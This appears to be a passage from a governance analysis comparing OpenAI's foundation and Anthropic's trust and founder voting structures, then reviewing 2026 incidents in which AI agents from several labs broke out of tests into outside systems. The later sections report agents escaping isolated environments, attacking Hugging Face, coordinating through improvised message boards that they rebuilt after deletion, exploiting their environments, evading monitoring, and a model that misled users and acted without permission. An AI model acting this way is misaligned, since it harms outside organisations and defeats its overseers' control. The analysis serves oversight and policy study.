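Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the agreement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that outsiders can hardly tell how well such a company is governed, because the law doesn't require it to publish much. When CalMatters asked in October 2025 what would keep the Foundation independent, OpenAI did not reply, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

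Staff may matter more than the number of independent directors. The committee's members are part-time, and as of September 2026 Not For Private Gain had found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to give away money, and Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

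Under the memorandum, the company must provide the Foundation with whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore demand a team of full-time safety engineers with access to the models. If the committee has no staff of its own, that is probably because the Foundation's board hasn't asked for any.

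### The word "safely"

In its tax forms for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the form for 2024, filed in late 2025, the mission became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The scholar who noticed the change argued in The Conversation that it would be hard to hold either board responsible for safety if the mission didn't mention it. OpenAI still mentions safety when it explains the mission on its website.

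The change probably had little direct legal effect, because the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation defines its purpose and the memorandum left that purpose unchanged. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the original mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. One advantage of the new wording is that OpenAI could in principle ensure that AGI benefits everyone by helping another developer, as it promises in its charter to do in some circumstances. The old wording committed it to building the technology itself.

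Still, the critics have a point that the mission gives directors too little guidance for safety decisions, in which they may consider nothing else. One director could argue for delaying a risky medical model because an accident might harm millions of people, while another could argue for releasing it because it might cure millions. Both would be ignoring profit, as the rule requires, and considering only whether the model "benefits all of humanity", but the rule doesn't specify how much risk to accept.

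### $167 billion and a stock-market listing

At the end of 2025, the Foundation held OpenAI shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, about $167 billion in total, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year. Observer reported in March that the Foundation planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026.

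This wealth gives the Foundation a reason to dislike delays. If holding back a model lowered the value of OpenAI's shares by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.4 billion on paper, or 34 times what it gave away in 2025. It will also receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would require average growth of about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that this target could bias the committee towards speed. The directors don't receive this money, and the mission-only rule forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests, which should include the Foundation's. But a director might believe that a richer Foundation could do more good, and would then find it easy to see a profitable release as good for humanity.

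OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The Foundation can appoint directors as long as it keeps its Class N shares, so a listing alone would not end that power. But selling new shares would dilute the Foundation's stake. If the stake fell from 26% to 20%, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would require about 83% of the other votes, down from about 90%.

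A listing would also make it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit against other interests. They now need to hold 2% of OpenAI, which was worth about $10 billion in October 2025, when the Foundation's stake implied a value of about $500 billion for the company. After a listing, they would need only $2 million in shares. An investor who disliked a delay would have a reason to argue that it was a commercial decision, where profit counts, rather than a safety decision, where it doesn't. OpenAI has never published a definition that would settle which kind of decision it was.

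Outsiders would benefit from a listing because OpenAI would have to describe its structure and the risks to investors in a prospectus. Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm before listing that the committee's rights will survive. The memorandum guarantees the power to halt releases, but the wider approval right depends on the unpublished contract. OpenAI and the Foundation can amend that contract, as long as they promptly send any important changes to California's attorney general.

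## Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's whole board, while Anthropic splits that power between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors, and Anthropic's seven founders control the vote on the others. The investors who own most of the company can't outvote either group.

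The founders got their special votes as part of Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and the founders sold another 23 million of their own. Private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to more than $107 billion, the most any company had raised by going public. The shares closed at $97.17 that day.

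### Five classes of shares

Anthropic told investors that no public company had a directly comparable structure, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The table combines descriptions of the prospectus from Financial Express and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic had to publish the prospectus before the sale. "General votes" cover ordinary shareholder business, including electing the directors whom the trust doesn't choose.

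| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

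Founder LLC is a separate company whose members are the seven founders. Each founder has one vote within it, and a majority of them decides how it casts its entire 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Even if every Class A shareholder opposed them, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%, however many new shares Anthropic issued.

The seven founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Four founders with average holdings would own less than 6% but could win any general vote against the other three and every outside investor. When all seven agree, their margin is wider because their Class A shares add roughly another 5 percentage points.

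A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". As members leave, fewer people control the same 50.1%. If only three were left, two of them could direct that 50.1%. The special share starts to lapse once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

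After that, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once used such staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, according to a Reuters report on KSL. An investor who won every election for an ordinary seat would need several years to replace all those directors, and the new directors would still be a minority as long as the trust kept its share of the board. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but expects this to begin only well after the transformative AI that Anthropic is trying to build has arrived. The founders' votes are therefore likely to be in force when Anthropic makes the decisions that worry people most.

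### The trust's fourth seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust elects four directors, and Founder LLC and the Class A shareholders elect the other three, who include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, who chairs the board. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the vote for those three seats, so four founders can fill all of them.

According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust can fill three of those four seats by itself, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, to appoint or remove the seventh director. Head Topics is an aggregator, so its account deserves some caution, but thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, also describes one of the trust's seats as "trickier" than the rest. The founders could refuse the trust's candidates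 for that seat but couldn't install their own. If they deadlocked, the board would have three directors from each side.

The founders have this influence partly because of an exemption in Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, and a controlled company does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic was therefore able to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on that committee, which helps the founders influence one of the trust's own seats. The committees that oversee Anthropic's accounts and executives' pay still have only independent directors.

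*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust's fourth board seat was vacant on 7 October, shortly before the listing. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. If the board tied, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote. loops expected Anthropic to rewrite its certificate of incorporation before listing, so the tie rule may have changed since. If it hasn't, and the fourth seat is empty, Amodei could break a tie to pass a proposal that all three of the trust's directors opposed.

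### Who chooses and who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees, who together vote its one share. Neil "Buddy" Shah, a leader in global health, chairs it. The others include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. If all five places are filled and the trustees decide by simple majority, three people can choose most of Anthropic's board. However, the trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check the voting rule.

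The founders helped choose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither shareholders nor the public can vote them out. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's structure is one of the most interesting experiments he has seen in corporate governance. But he called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In his view, the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

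Founders who worry about AI risk have reason to pick trustees who share that worry, but trustees who owe their appointment to the founders' circle may find it hard to believe that the founders have become the problem.

The trustees' expertise also matters. thezvi thinks the trust looks well suited to governance in general but not to AI safety. Its members once included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A trustee without his training can still see that executives are withholding information, but is more likely to need help judging whether a reassuring safety report is wrong.

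It is hard to tell how secure the trust's powers are. Before the listing, Anthropic needed the trust's consent and large majorities of several other share classes to convert the Class T share into an ordinary one. loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. thezvi concludes that under the new structure, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

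If thezvi is right, the trust is strongest in a dispute that divides the founders from their staff. In 2023, OpenAI's employees, who had money at stake, overwhelmingly backed their chief executive against the board. Class E at least gives the votes to people who have promised to give away some of their money and may care more about the mission than the share price. But they might also trust Amodei's view of the mission more than the trustees'.

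### What the trust could do in a crisis

If the trustees learned that Amodei was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could not dismiss him themselves and would have to work through the board. An Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and NDTV Profit finds no direct power of that kind in the prospectus.

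Four of the seven directors would have to vote for dismissal. If the three whom the founders elect oppose it, all four of the trust's directors must agree. If each of the four independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them did would be 41%. The trust could raise that chance by replacing the three directors it controls outright with people who already shared its concern. If those three were certain to vote for dismissal, the chance would be 80%, because only the seventh director's vote would be in doubt. The trust can't replace that director without the nominating committee's consent, and if the seat is empty, the trust's other three directors are one vote short.

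Even this calculation overstates the trust's power. New directors owe the company the same duties as the old ones, so they can't simply vote as the trustees wish. They would have to read the evidence and probably hear Amodei's side. Skipping those steps would repeat the mistakes of OpenAI's directors in 2023, but if the steps took a month, the model might be released before the board acted. The directors could instead order a delay, which would need the same majority but be less disruptive than dismissing anyone.

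After OpenAI's board crisis, investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. Israel had a point, since Anthropic's directors have duties to investors that the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit did not. But a board can still remove a chief executive whom most of the staff support, and now that Anthropic is listed, a falling share price could add to the pressure to reinstate him.

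Two features of the structure would help Anthropic's board resist pressure from shareholders and founders. The trust's directors don't need shareholders' votes to keep their seats. The founders would also risk losing power if they walked out, as many at OpenAI threatened to do, because a founder who quits can lose membership of Founder LLC. If five of the seven left and no successors took their places, the special share would start to lapse. However, ordinary employees would give up no such power by following Amodei to another company.

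### The Responsible Scaling Policy after February 2026

The trust can block a model directly in one situation. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead with a model, but the trust and the board must both approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that rivals' models already pose.

This is weaker than a power in the company's certificate of incorporation, because the board can rewrite the policy. The prospectus doesn't seem to make up for this. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any "explicit mandate" for executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both are used to running large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher. OpenAI's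 Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, is chaired by a computer scientist and has a written right to halt releases.

The power to rewrite the policy matters, as Anthropic showed in February 2026 when it adopted version 3.0 and dropped the promise to stop training at a set capability threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The board must approve changes to the policy, so the directors share responsibility for this one with the executives. The trust could not restore the promise by itself, but it could elect directors who would, provided they made up a majority of the board.

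Anthropic argued in part that rivals would carry on regardless, so if only the careful companies stopped, the careless ones would build the most capable systems and the careful ones would lose their influence over the industry's behavior. This is a serious argument, but it depends on how little a lone pause would achieve. In the earlier example of two racing companies, the chance of catastrophe fell from 40% to 30% when one of them slowed down alone, though that company lost a lot of money. To justify dropping the promise on safety grounds, Anthropic has to believe either that the real benefit of stopping alone is much smaller than this or that losing its lead would do more harm than stopping would prevent.

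Critics of such policies worry that companies will lower their standards together. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think a framework should commit a company to pause if its safeguards fall short, and they warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken everyone's standards over time. If two companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts a model up to 10% riskier than its rival's latest, these small increases could raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level after ten releases.

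The old policy was not especially strict either. Stelling and colleagues graded a version from before the February change and gave Anthropic 34%, the highest score of the 12, against a median of 18%. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic did much better than most on one point because few other companies described a role like its Responsible Scaling Officer. But most of the frameworks let companies decide whether to pause, and version 3.0 moved Anthropic closer to that norm.

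On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would spend "as long as is necessary" on training and releasing its models to be confident of their safety. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Shares Surge on Nasdaq Debut Reaching 1.44 Trillion Cap*. Taken literally, this is close to the promise that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but the speech sets no threshold for a pause and gives nobody the right to demand one. The prospectus is more guarded. thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic will give outside evaluators access on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

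### Protection from investors

The founders' defenders can point to the warnings in the prospectus. Anthropic tells investors there that it may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", and that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. It also warns that its structure could discourage an unwanted takeover, and that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so these warnings don't prove that Anthropic will sacrifice profits, but they make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told.

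Some evidence suggests that Anthropic gives up revenue. According to the prospectus, it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's cybersecurity abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety. The Mythos decision is stronger evidence, since a company may skip image generation just to concentrate on a more profitable product. Anthropic's executives also refused the Pentagon's terms before the founders had their special votes, so the new structure wasn't necessary for that decision, though it would make it much harder for angry shareholders to punish the founders for a similar decision later.

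The same votes protect the founders if they become reckless. Khaleej Times reports that their combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which would still leave them about $30 billion, or $4.3 billion each on average. Unlike the trustees, they would gain a great deal from a rising share price. They may also want to beat OpenAI for non-financial reasons. The votes that let them refuse investors' demands to release a model early would also let them release one early over outside investors' objections. The investors' main remaining recourse would be a lawsuit.

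That leaves the trust as the main internal check on Anthropic's founders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, said in a news story reproduced by Head Topics that the trust can hold the company to account on AI safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly. Outsiders know of no case of the trust removing a director over a safety dispute, so they can't tell whether the trustees have been satisfied or reluctant to use their main power.

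Special votes also don't protect Anthropic from its bills, but the company could afford to hold back a model for several months. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it has since raised about $105 billion for itself from the listing and the private sales. That would cover roughly four or five years of cloud payments without any revenue, before salaries and other costs. thezvi puts all of its computing commitments at about $800 billion, and if those fell due over the same period, the money would last two to three years. On either figure, if Anthropic releases a model too early, its executives will find it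 hard to blame a shortage of money.

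## How the companies acted when their AI agents broke into outside systems

In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent and Anthropic has a trust, while Meta and Google have neither. If those structures make a company more careful, OpenAI and Anthropic should have noticed the break-ins sooner, disclosed them faster or been more willing to stop than Meta and Google.

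### Who controls Meta, SpaceX and Google DeepMind

Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and his special shares give him a majority of the votes. If Meta's directors dismissed him, he could replace them and take his job back, without the help from employees and Microsoft that Altman needed in 2023. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns his AI business. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has superiors who can overrule him.

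None of the three has a safety trust or a nonprofit parent. This makes a reckless leader harder to restrain, especially at Meta and SpaceX. It also means Zuckerberg or Musk could stop a dangerous model without anyone else's vote.

### Warnings at OpenAI in May and June

OpenAI had told its agents to find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off the usual safeguards to see how far they could go. It intended the test environments to have no internet access. By 26 May some agents had reached the web anyway, and an internal team noticed, according to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, but the employees on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before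 Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later, on 11 July, and lasted until 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware that the agents were its own, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July OpenAI identified an attack on its internal systems and began revoking the stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some as well, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident. By that time Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

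OpenAI has since written that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though this is easier to see now than it was in June. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data, so the alert may have looked like one of many. But OpenAI also ran its evaluations on a separate system that nobody monitored by default, and managers could have changed that without a scientific breakthrough.

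The technology still made the managers' job much harder. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that OpenAI erased the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they relied on, but the agents set up another board within days of testing resuming. Halting the evaluation on 27 June would therefore have prevented the attack only if OpenAI had waited to resume it until engineers closed the agents' route out.

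On 27 June, the employees on call held the real authority over the evaluation. A more independent board would have made a difference only if it had already changed the rules those employees worked under. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples of such rules. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move by a preset amount, and any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line without fear of punishment. OpenAI could similarly have required evaluations to stop whenever agents reached the internet, and senior staff to justify any restart.

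Under a rule like that, OpenAI would lose 50 days of testing for every attack it prevented if each halt lasted a day and only one alert in 50 came before a real attack. That delay may be justified when the agents are skilled hackers, but it helps explain why a tired engineer would rather let a test finish.

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from OpenAI. The nonprofit evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack but not the warnings in May and June or the week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents, which would reveal the most about the company's management.

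### Four companies compared

OpenAI's disclosure of its own incidents prompted Anthropic to search roughly 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had reached the internet from an outside partner's test environment and entered organisations' live systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the first three on 30 July and that the evaluations dated back to April. Those three amount to about one incident per 47,000 transcripts, so it isn't surprising that nobody had come across them by chance.

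Using outside testers did not prevent such accidents at OpenAI either. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), the cases at Google and Meta came to light only after OpenAI's. Much less is known about them.

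| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | Agents attacked Hugging Face and entered other outside systems | Claude models entered outside systems in three, later four, incidents | A system entered another company's systems during tests | A system entered another company's systems during tests |
| When staff first saw signs | Late May | Late July, in a search of old transcripts | Unclear | Unclear |
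| When leaders understood | Company made the link on 20 July; unclear when Altman knew | By 30 July | Unclear | Unclear |
| Who disclosed it, and how soon | Hugging Face, three days after the attack ended; OpenAI, about ten days after it began | Anthropic, up to about three months after the event | Unclear who; public by late September | Unclear who; public by late September |
| What the company held back | Some training for two weeks in August; more training from late September; GPT-6.1 Astra | Outside cyber evaluations, and riskier training environments for several weeks | A Muse model, for an unclear period | Unclear |
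| Who is on record | Head of safety systems explained why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 | No individual | Zuckerberg spoke about the delay | No individual |

The ten-day figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* summarises. OpenAI took far longer to tell the Australian government. One of its agents breached an Australian government website in June, and the government heard about it only in September, through an email to a public mailbox. OpenAI could have contacted the right official without solving alignment. It later said that its models had accessed four Australian government sites without authorisation, and apologised for how it had responded.

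What the boards did is mostly unknown. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the attack, which came after the harm. No board at the four companies is publicly known to have ordered an evaluation to stop while the company's agents were loose, and no public information shows when Anthropic's trustees or Meta's or Alphabet's directors learned what had happened.

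On this evidence, the two companies with special structures, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not quick to notice. OpenAI had seen signs for more than six weeks before the attack, and Anthropic missed its earliest incident for about three months. We can't tell whether Meta and Google did better, because there are no dates for them to compare with OpenAI's. The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI and Anthropic if their structures encouraged them to disclose more, since a company that publishes a 37-page account of its failures will look worse than one that publishes a paragraph.

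### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that prepares models for release. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The following month, another OpenAI model exploited a flaw in its network settings during a test and got answers from an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training of its most powerful models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

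On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not been involved in the chatbot incident. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without their permission. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said that OpenAI wants a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but that the same persistence can lead it to go around a restriction. GPT-6.1 gave up less easily than earlier models, so OpenAI held back a product with an improvement customers would pay for.

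Beaumont attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers raised. If so, the company's ordinary safety process worked in this case without any visible pressure from the Foundation's board. Jain is an employee, though, and it isn't clear whether she made the decision or only explained it.

The delay was fairly short. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, Sol, is dated 17 November, seven weeks after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. It has a section on OpenAI's internal use of the models, the stage at which the summer's incidents occurred. Mowshowitz notes that by 19 November the models were out and users were giving feedback. It is unclear exactly when OpenAI lifted the September pause.

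Anthropic also stopped some work. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

A company with a nonprofit parent, a company with a trust and a company that one man controls all held something back. This is evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which no company can risk waiting while its rivals carry on. It is also evidence that a company does not need a special structure to pause.

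But all three companies had selfish reasons to be careful, whoever appointed their directors. A model that breaks into other people's systems is hard to sell and invites lawsuits. Florida was already suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general asked a court to require additional safeguards before the company developed new models. The podcaster Rob Wiblin argues that AI companies also fear their employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys" and leave, and that this is part of why the companies respond to criticism.

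The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust would do if safety and profit really conflicted. A better test would be whether to delay for a year over a danger that customers can't see and prosecutors don't know about, but nobody is publicly known to have faced that choice.

### What safety ratings add

Four companies are too few to separate the effect of governance from luck. If observers with full information ranked all four by how well they handled their incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the top two places one time in six even if governance made no difference. The companies also differ in other ways that could matter. Google and Meta are much older and larger, with long experience of defending their networks, while OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very quickly around a single technology.

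In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded 12 AI companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it treats them and who is responsible for this work. For each company and criterion, the raters gave a score, quoted the relevant passage and explained their reasoning. The companies' scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

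The raters also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the 12 on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best existing practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

The typical company could raise its score most on governance, just by copying what rivals already promise. On risk analysis, even a company that copied every rival's best idea would score 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this may be because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still in development. If they are right, governance is easier to improve soon than risk analysis. Improving it wouldn't necessarily reduce the danger more, because the scores measure what companies have written down,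 not how much harm each practice prevents.

The study did identify weaknesses that mattered in 2026. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and their plans for handling a loss of control over AI systems mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. An internal auditor with the right to inspect OpenAI's evaluations might have asked why nobody monitored them by default.

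The scores were much less useful for predicting which companies would have trouble. Anthropic scored highest, yet its models entered outside systems without anyone at the company noticing. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match what companies actually do, and that scoring involves subjective judgment. A company could also raise its score by writing better documents without changing its practices.

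The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers more than the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six areas. The institute also surveys the companies, so part of its evidence is self-reported. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had commissioned outside tests of its o3 model before release and named METR, Apollo Research and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes among its partners.

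A company can truthfully report that outsiders tested its model without saying how thorough the testing was. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time. Two companies could both report outside testing even if one gave the testers an afternoon and the other gave them months.

The number of incidents differs by source. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page lists a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour that came with six initial reports. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two may be counting different things, and an attorney general who is suing has reason to include more incidents. Outsiders can't tell what explains the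 difference unless someone can examine the company's records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access to those records. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to work there with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several ways agents could have escaped OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

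In three weeks, two visitors found weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had missed or left open. But the public learned very little from their work. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and METR and Redwood could not disclose that it had done so.

Anthropic's arrangement is much more generous. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic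 removed.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. To reduce the risk of leaks, METR keeps this team's work from its other researchers, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on different projects. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

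OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Some information off limits; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
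| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader second study awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The restrictions on Apollo show how far this is from working at OpenAI. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee told them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can still say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

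Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (WXPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers recently dismissed by OpenAI, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a follow-up in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about release decisions, which will be an early sign of whether OpenAI deepens those relationships.

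Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are worth having but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This gap is serious after the events of the summer, because a researcher who studies one training run may learn why agents misbehave but probably won't learn why the staff on call let an evaluation continue, or whether anyone told the board. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents at OpenAI. It has more scope to do so at Anthropic, where it can publish its views on incidents and company practices.

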